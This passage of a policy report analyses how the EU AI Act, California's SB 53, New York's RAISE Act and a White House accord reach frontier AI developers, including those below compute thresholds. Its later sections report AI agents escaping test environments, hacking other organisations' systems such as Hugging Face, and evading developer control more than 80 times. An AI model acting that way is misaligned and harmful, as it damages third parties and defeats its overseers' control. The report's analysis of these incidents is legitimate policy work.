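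Whether the model was placed on the EU market depends on where Anthropic made it available. Supplying it to even one organisation for commercial use in the EU would have been enough. If an organisation used the model only in the United States and sold the repaired software in Europe, the sale alone would not place the model on the EU market, because the software would contain the results of the model's work but not the model.

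Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and its testing, for Claude Mythos Preview. Pistillo cites the card's discussion of internal deployment. SB 53 accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. The card's publication does not show whether Anthropic also notified the European Commission or sent California a summary of risks from in-house use.

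### OpenAI's mathematics papers

OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

Publishing these papers did not count as deploying the model under California law, because readers received its output but could not use the model itself, so publication did not trigger a transparency report. If training the model took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI's framework had to cover its in-house use, and OpenAI had to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. Below that threshold, SB 53's in-house duties did not apply to the model, regardless of its mathematical ability.

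In the EU, OpenAI could argue that it had supplied only proofs and had kept the model in-house. The Commission could reply that the model was essential to something OpenAI provided to others, since there would have been no papers without it. The Commission's argument would be stronger if OpenAI had sold the proofs or produced them for customers.

OpenAI could also invoke the exclusion for science, because mathematics is scientific research by any ordinary definition. The exclusion would cover a model built and used only for mathematics, but probably not a general model that the company also used for other work. The outcome is also uncertain if OpenAI placed a general model inside a system designed solely for proving theorems. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", which might exclude the specialised system even though the model inside it has other uses.

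If OpenAI planned to release the model in the EU and expected it to exceed 10^25 operations, under the Commission's reading it would have had to notify the Commission before the main training run, long before the papers appeared. The papers do not show whether OpenAI sent that notification or an internal-use summary to California. California keeps those summaries confidential, so the lack of a public copy would not show that a developer had failed to send one.

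## Powers to reach developers below the thresholds

A model trained with less compute than a legal threshold can be as capable as models above it. The European Commission can apply the EU's stricter duties to such a model through a decision about that model alone. No authority in California or New York can do this, although New York's regulator can clarify how the state's law applies. The US federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which six companies signed in September 2026.

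### The EU's capability test

A model belongs in the EU's systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations that performs as well as the most advanced models is therefore in the class without any decision from the Commission, and its provider has the stricter duties from the moment the model reaches that level.

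Providers would struggle to apply this test to their own models. The Act refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which the Commission can specify in a delegated act but is not known to have specified. JRC (2025), an announcement from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a worldwide pool of experts who worked on methods for identifying models that might pose systemic risk. Their work informed the Commission's guidelines, but these set no test score and do not make clear whether a model must match the leaders at most tasks or only at one, such as coding.

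The required level of ability also rises over time. The European Commission expects it to change as models improve and risks evolve. A small developer that reproduces a dangerous ability two years after the leaders might therefore have a model that falls short of the capability test.

### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also designate a model with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, several of which cover things the compute count doesn't measure.

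| Criterion | Use for a model below 10^25 operations |
| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | Identifies large sparse models, which need little training compute for their size |
| Quality or size of the training data | Can take account of good data from a larger model |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | Lets the Commission estimate compute from other facts |
| Types of input and output | Draws attention to special types, such as biological sequences |
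| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Measures ability, whatever produced it |
| Reach in the EU market | Presumes high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access |
| Number of registered end users | Shows how widely people use the model |

The annex does not weight the criteria or require a model to meet a minimum number of them. The Commission can change the criteria by delegated act.

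Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to distil its best model into a smaller one. The smaller model scores almost as well on most tests, and 12,000 European businesses use it. The Commission would have a strong case for designating the smaller model based on its ability and reach. It could also treat the larger model's contribution as evidence of data quality, even though the compute count excludes the larger model's training.

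A popular model without high-impact capabilities is a harder case. The words "or an impact" in Article 51 suggest that the Commission could designate it for its reach alone. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider could argue that its model cannot pose systemic risk. The Commission's reading gives more meaning to the word "impact", while the provider's fits the definition better.

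Designation removes only the compute condition. The model must still be general-purpose, and its provider must have placed it on the EU market. If a developer is right that purely in-house use falls outside the Act, the Commission cannot bring the model under the Act by designating it. It also cannot designate a model that designs proteins but does little else, however dangerous the results might be.

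### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, it can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission can then investigate, but it does not have to designate the model.

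The Act is slightly inconsistent about these alerts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces a passage describing them as a way to tell the AI Office about models that may belong in the class, but Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. This should make little practical difference, because the Commission can respond to any alert by acting on its own initiative.

The quality of the panel's alerts depends on the information it has. It can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it first needs a reason to look at that provider. The panel had held only two regular meetings by the end of November 2026.

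### Finding a model that nobody has to report

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only when it passes 10^25 operations or makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider that trains an equally capable model from scratch with 6 × 10^24 operations has no duty to notify. It may owe all the other duties for systemic-risk models, but the Commission would have to discover the model on its own.

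This is narrower than the wording of the Act. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The summary on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 52*, likewise mentions models that meet "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". A court could therefore decide that a provider below the threshold must notify. The Commission would still find it awkward to fine a provider for following the Commission's guidelines.

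The Commission could close the gap with a delegated act that also required notification on another ground, such as a score on a set of tests. The guidelines allow for this, since they limit notification to the two events only "in the absence of a delegated act". However, test scores are easier to manipulate than compute, so the tests would have to be varied and partly secret. Someone would also have to run them on models whose providers had reported nothing.

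The Commission can already ask the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model for the model's technical documentation, which includes the training compute. This helps once officials suspect a particular model. Providers of free and open-source models below the threshold do not have to keep this documentation, but outsiders can download and test those models. A closed model that a small company sells to a few customers is harder to find, because it may have no public test scores and few users who would notice its abilities.

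Once the Commission knows about a model, it can evaluate the model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### When the duties begin and end

The routes into the systemic-risk class differ in when the duties start and in how a provider can leave.

| Route | Who acts first | Stricter duties begin | Procedure for leaving the class |
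| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute above 10^25 | Provider notifies | When the model meets the threshold | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Equal capabilities with less compute | Nobody has to notify, under the guidelines | When the model reaches those capabilities | None in Article 52 if the provider does not notify |
| Designation for equivalent capabilities or impact | Commission | When the provider learns of the decision | Request for reassessment after six months |
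| Designation after a failure to notify | Commission | When the model first met the condition | No reassessment procedure in Article 52 |

Suppose a provider releases a model below the threshold in January, the AI Office notices its abilities in June, and the Commission designates it in September for equivalent capabilities. The stricter duties under that decision begin only after customers have used the model for eight months, and the provider may never have assessed its systemic risks. The Commission could argue that the model had matched the most advanced ones since January, but it would have to prove this without an agreed test. Designation is easier, but it comes too late to affect the release.

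If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the later designation applies retroactively, so the provider cannot gain time by hiding the model. A 2026 EU regulation sets out the procedure for fining such a provider. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond with evidence.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated for equivalent capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. For example, the leading models may have improved so much that the designated one is no longer close to them. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

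This procedure does not help a provider that thinks the original decision was wrong, because its reasons would not be new. The provider would have to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

The Commission is not known to have designated any model by early December 2026. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep the list up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list is known to have appeared. The Commission could have designated a model without announcing it, but with no known example, developers below the threshold have little basis for predicting when it would use this power.

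### Arguing a model out of the class

A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. At 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the provider must therefore show that its model is not among the most advanced, whereas at 9 × 10^24 the Commission must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs.

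Providers should submit actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises them to add details of the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools. Forecasts matter because providers often have to notify the Commission before training begins. They can use scaling laws to estimate the finished model's scores from those of smaller models.

The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. If the largest training runs have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations, as recent growth rates suggest, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 used roughly 300 times less compute than the leading models. That gap is a good argument for the provider, but efficiency varies so much between developers that the provider would still need test results. The argument should fail for a distilled model that scores close to the leading models, even if its compute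 is only just above the threshold.

Safety measures do not take a model out of the class. Even if a provider has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present and expects the provider to keep managing it. This makes sense because users can sometimes get around a model's refusals, and someone who steals the parameters may be able to remove the refusals.

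The provider must comply with the stricter duties while it waits, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially, for example if the finished model performs much better than forecast. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later.

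Article 52 allows a provider to present these arguments "with its notification" but has no procedure for a model that later falls behind newer ones. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment every six months. A provider whose model entered the class through its compute has no such right, even if the model was a leading one in 2024 and is now ordinary. The Commission could solve this by accepting later requests or by raising the threshold.

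### California's lost power and New York's office

An earlier version of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would have let the Attorney General change its definition of covered developers by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power before passing the bill, and the Department of Technology can now only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

The lost power would have let the Attorney General change the definition for every developer by regulation, whereas the European Commission can designate a single model. The Attorney General would also have needed to publish a proposal and allow at least 45 days for public comment, which would have been too slow for a model already on sale. A regulation could still have been faster than a new statute. For example, the Attorney General might have added companies that distil small models from frontier ones, without waiting for the next legislative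 session.

There were two reasonable arguments for removing this power. A company that plans a training run months in advance needs to know which duties will apply, and the official who prosecutes violations would also have decided which developers the law covered. Giving the power to a separate agency could have met the second objection, but the final law gives it to no agency.

New York's amended RAISE Act created an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The department could use its rulemaking power to settle some open questions in the law, such as what counts as gross revenue, when a model is "operating" in New York and whether the compute used to generate private training data counts.

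These details could bring some developers under the law. If a rule counted data generation, for example, a company whose training run alone stayed below 10^26 operations could become a frontier developer in New York. The company could challenge the rule in court, because the statute does not mention data generation.

The department could not lower the threshold to 10^25 operations or designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24. The legislature wrote the threshold into the statute, and New York's courts limit how far agencies can make policy. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made choices that belonged to the legislature. A rule that replaced the act's threshold would be even easier to challenge, since it would contradict the statute.

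China's regulators have more discretion than regulators in either state, but they can use it under the Interim Measures only when someone offers a service to the mainland public.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to companies because they signed it, whatever their revenue or training compute. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

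- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents.

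The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord refers vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The commitments became more specific in December. Officials and company leaders had agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

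For the companies that signed, the accord can fill gaps in the state laws. California's lawmakers removed compulsory audits from SB 53, but the signatories have now promised to hire auditors. The promise covers training as well as deployment, so it can apply to a model that the company never releases. It may also matter for Meta and Nvidia, neither of which was known in mid-2025 to have trained a model above the American compute threshold.

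Parts of the accord could become enforceable indirectly. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework, so a signatory that writes the accord's controls into that framework must carry them out. The Federal Trade Commission, which has often brought cases over broken privacy promises, could also take action for deception against a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. But a signatory that hires a weak auditor and makes no false statement about it would probably face no penalty.

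The accord does much less about the developers that the thresholds miss. Most of the signatories are large companies that the state laws already cover or soon will. Start-ups that distil capable models for a few million dollars have not signed. Neither have Mistral, the Chinese developers, or well-funded laboratories with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence. The government can invite them to join, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to accept.

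A voluntary commitment is therefore more useful for adding duties than for reaching more developers. It can also test a measure before lawmakers adopt it. If the new audits uncover problems that the companies' own teams missed, Congress will have better evidence for making audits compulsory. It would then need its own trigger to determine which companies the requirement covers.

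## What staying outside saves, and whether firms do it

A developer that stays below a threshold saves the cost of complying and cannot be fined for complying badly. But it usually has to train a weaker model or give up customers, which probably costs most developers much more than they save. By early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have kept a training run small to avoid a legal duty.

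### The maximum penalties

The table draws on Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) for the EU and on Morrison Foerster for the two states.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can face it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
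| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Large frontier developers |

The maximum European fine is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A provider with €20 billion of turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also impose fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

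An order to withdraw or recall a model could hurt a provider more than a fine. Cornelißen explains that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

American penalties are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the March 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. A $1 million penalty is about 1.4% of that, although a developer could commit several violations at once.

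China's Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in other laws and otherwise lets regulators issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

### What compliance costs

Developers have published little about what compliance costs them, and the available estimates are rough. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate the work required by New York's original RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the higher figure comes to $560,000. Language models are a weak source for such estimates, and the figure covers legal and administrative work better than difficult safety tests.

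In a study supporting the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. Their estimate concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, so it excludes the evaluations and security that systemic-risk models need.

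A team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each, a more generous assumption, would cost $10 million a year. That is about 14% of the compute cost of a training run at the American threshold. At the EU threshold, where Heim and Koessler estimated a compute cost of $7 million, the team would cost more than the compute. If compliance costs lead anyone to train a smaller model, the most likely candidate is a modest developer near 10^25 operations.

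The leading laboratories would save much less by staying outside these laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published safety frameworks before any of the laws applied, so they would pay for much of this work anyway.

### What a smaller model costs

Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute goes with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, which gives a rough idea of what a developer loses by stopping at the American threshold. The table assumes that the full run would have scored 50% and uses the estimate of $70 million per 10^26 operations.

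| Planned training run | Compute cost saved by stopping at 10^26 | Score after stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $7 million | 49% |
| 2 × 10^26 | $70 million | 44% |
| 5 × 10^26 | $280 million | 37% |
| 10^27 | $630 million | 31% |

A developer that planned 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop early and lose almost nothing, but one that planned 10^27 would end up with a much worse product if it stopped at the same point. These scores are only illustrative, because the relationship between compute and scores describes differences between many models, and a developer could recover some of the loss through distillation or better data.

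Even a small loss of quality can cost more than compliance. If a company with $2 billion in annual sales loses 1% of them to a rival with a slightly better model, it loses $20 million, twice the cost of the team of 20.

The revenue test is similar. A company would be foolish to turn away $100 million of sales to stay below $500 million and avoid the heavier state duties. But a company on course for $502 million might delay a few contracts until January, which would cost it very little and keep it in the lighter tier for another year.

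In China, staying outside the rules means offering no public service on the mainland. Judging by the number of filings, many companies consider that market worth the effort of filing.

### Firms at thresholds in other fields

Economists look for avoidance by comparing the number of firms just below a legal threshold with the number just above it. If the rule has no effect, the two numbers should be similar. A cluster below the threshold, called bunching, suggests that firms are changing their size or the size they report.

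The best-known example is France, where many duties begin at 50 employees, including having a works council with wider powers and drawing up a formal plan for large layoffs. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this costs. They built a model in which the ablest managers run the largest firms, then found the regulatory cost that best explained the actual distribution of firm sizes. They estimated that the duties had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and that the total loss was 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages do not fall easily. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%.

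Gourio and Roys (2014) reached a much lower figure in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*. They treated the French rules mostly as a one-off cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees, and estimated it at about one year of an average employee's salary. In their model, removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. The cluster at 49 employees is good evidence that firms respond to the rules, but estimates of the damage depend heavily on the model.

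Some of the apparent French response was misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared companies' declared staff numbers with payroll records and concluded that many companies had under-reported their workforce, and so were breaking the rule rather than lawfully avoiding it.

American stock market rules are a closer comparison with frontier AI laws because they also require disclosure. Many of them apply once a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, passes a set amount. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found that companies clustered below several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. From the size of these clusters, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value in total.

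Banks also adjust their size in response to regulatory thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced stricter supervision for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter still for those above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used the resulting distortion in bank sizes to estimate the cost of the rules, and found it substantial but much lower than banks' own estimates. AI companies have the same reason to exaggerate when they lobby against a law, so lawmakers should treat their estimates with some caution.

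### Why AI developers may behave differently

A French company with 49 employees is nearly as productive as one with 50 and can stay that size for decades. But an AI developer that keeps its training runs at 10^26 operations while its rivals' runs grow 4.6-fold a year falls behind quickly. Based on the relationship Mertens and colleagues found, a one-year delay would cut a score of 50% to about 37%.

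Developers also spend little time near a threshold. A company that grows by 2% a year takes about five years to go from 45 employees to 50. A developer whose compute grows 4.6-fold a year grows by the same proportion in less than four weeks. Compute also rises in steps from one training run to the next, so many developers will go from well below a threshold to well above it without planning a run close to it.

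Avoidance is easier in AI for two reasons. A developer can set the size of a training run precisely in advance, whereas a listed company cannot control its share price. The developer can also make up for lost training by distilling a larger model or letting its model compute for longer before answering. French firms have fewer good substitutes for a fiftieth employee, although they can hire contractors or set up a second company.

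California's trigger also limits the reward for avoidance, because a developer that *has trained* a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if its next model is smaller. It can still avoid publishing a transparency report for the smaller model, but that saves much less than staying outside the law altogether.

### Small models with ordinary explanations

A few well-known models were trained with slightly less compute than the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but their histories do not suggest that developers were avoiding it. Alibaba used about 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train Qwen-2.5 72B in 2024. It had released another model with 72 billion parameters in November 2023, a few days before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. For Qwen-2.5, Alibaba kept that size and used six times as much training data, so the total probably came close to the threshold by coincidence.

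By the short formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B took at least 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, against an EU threshold of 10^25. Meta released it on the same day as Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly four times the threshold. A company trying to stay outside the stricter class would hardly have released both. The smaller model is useful because it is cheaper to run.

DeepSeek had a different reason to economise. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not a lack of money. The ban affected how DeepSeek trained its models, but unlike the safety laws, it applies however small the model is.

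Outsiders would struggle to see a cluster of models below 10^26 operations even if one existed. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a group of models that each took 9 × 10^25 operations could appear anywhere from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The French researchers also had precise staff numbers for thousands of firms, but very few developers train models this large.

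An internal document showing that a developer had planned a larger run and reduced it after legal advice would be better evidence. Such documents may exist without anyone outside the company knowing. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which could expose a developer that reports a false figure. These tools are less likely to expose lawful avoidance, because an employee who knew about it would have no violation to report.

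### What developers have said and done

Developers have openly threatened to respond to AI laws. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to California's legislature that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction went untested. Companies have an interest in making such warnings whether or not they would act on them.

Meta has come closest to documented avoidance, but by withholding a product, not by shrinking a training run. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models then withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. This was regulatory arbitrage, but Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until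 a year later.

A year after that announcement, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land. Meta was still bound by the law after refusing, but had to show its compliance in another way.

According to the same report, more than 40 large European businesses signed a letter asking the Commission to delay the rules. Lobbying often serves a large developer better than training a smaller model, because a higher threshold frees it from duties without making its model less capable. In California, lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying.

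Some companies have accepted duties before a law required them to. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and Pleias, a small French one, were among the first to sign the EU Code, although neither was known to have a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signing placed little burden on them, because the code's safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

Safety frameworks are stronger evidence, since they take real work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. Two of them, Naver of Korea and Cohere of Canada, published theirs even though neither had a known model above 10^26 operations. Both may have benefited, since a framework can help win cautious business customers. They could also change or abandon their frameworks without the penalties that SB 53 imposes on large frontier developers.

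### European enforcement so far

The Commission had announced no fine against a provider of general-purpose models by early December 2026. On 1 September it said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). These requests can lead to a formal investigation.

The number of companies suggests that many were below the systemic-risk threshold, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only twelve developers above it. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Some questions concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency. A small provider therefore cannot assume the AI Office will ignore it.

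The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' systems. One OpenAI incident affected the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

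It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies in these incidents could argue that their models were still in research and had not reached the EU market. If that argument succeeded, a developer whose model was well above the compute threshold could still owe no duties for what the model did during testing.

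### Complaints and lawsuits in California

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that its framework therefore required additional safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

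In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. OpenAI is large enough, and its models advanced enough, to meet the law's revenue and compute tests, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover the attack. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

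California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses it of obstructing the investigation.

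The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

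Four campaign groups filed a separate suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They asked a San Francisco court to order changes at all five (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

Unfair competition and nuisance law have no compute or revenue threshold, so a start-up that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and lets it attack another company could face the same kind of suit as OpenAI. Staying below the thresholds in SB 53 spares a developer the work of writing frameworks and reports, but not liability for the harm it causes. That makes staying below them less attractive to a careful developer. However, unfair competition and nuisance law usually apply only after something has gone wrong, and a developer outside SB 53 would not have had to tell the state about the risk beforehand.
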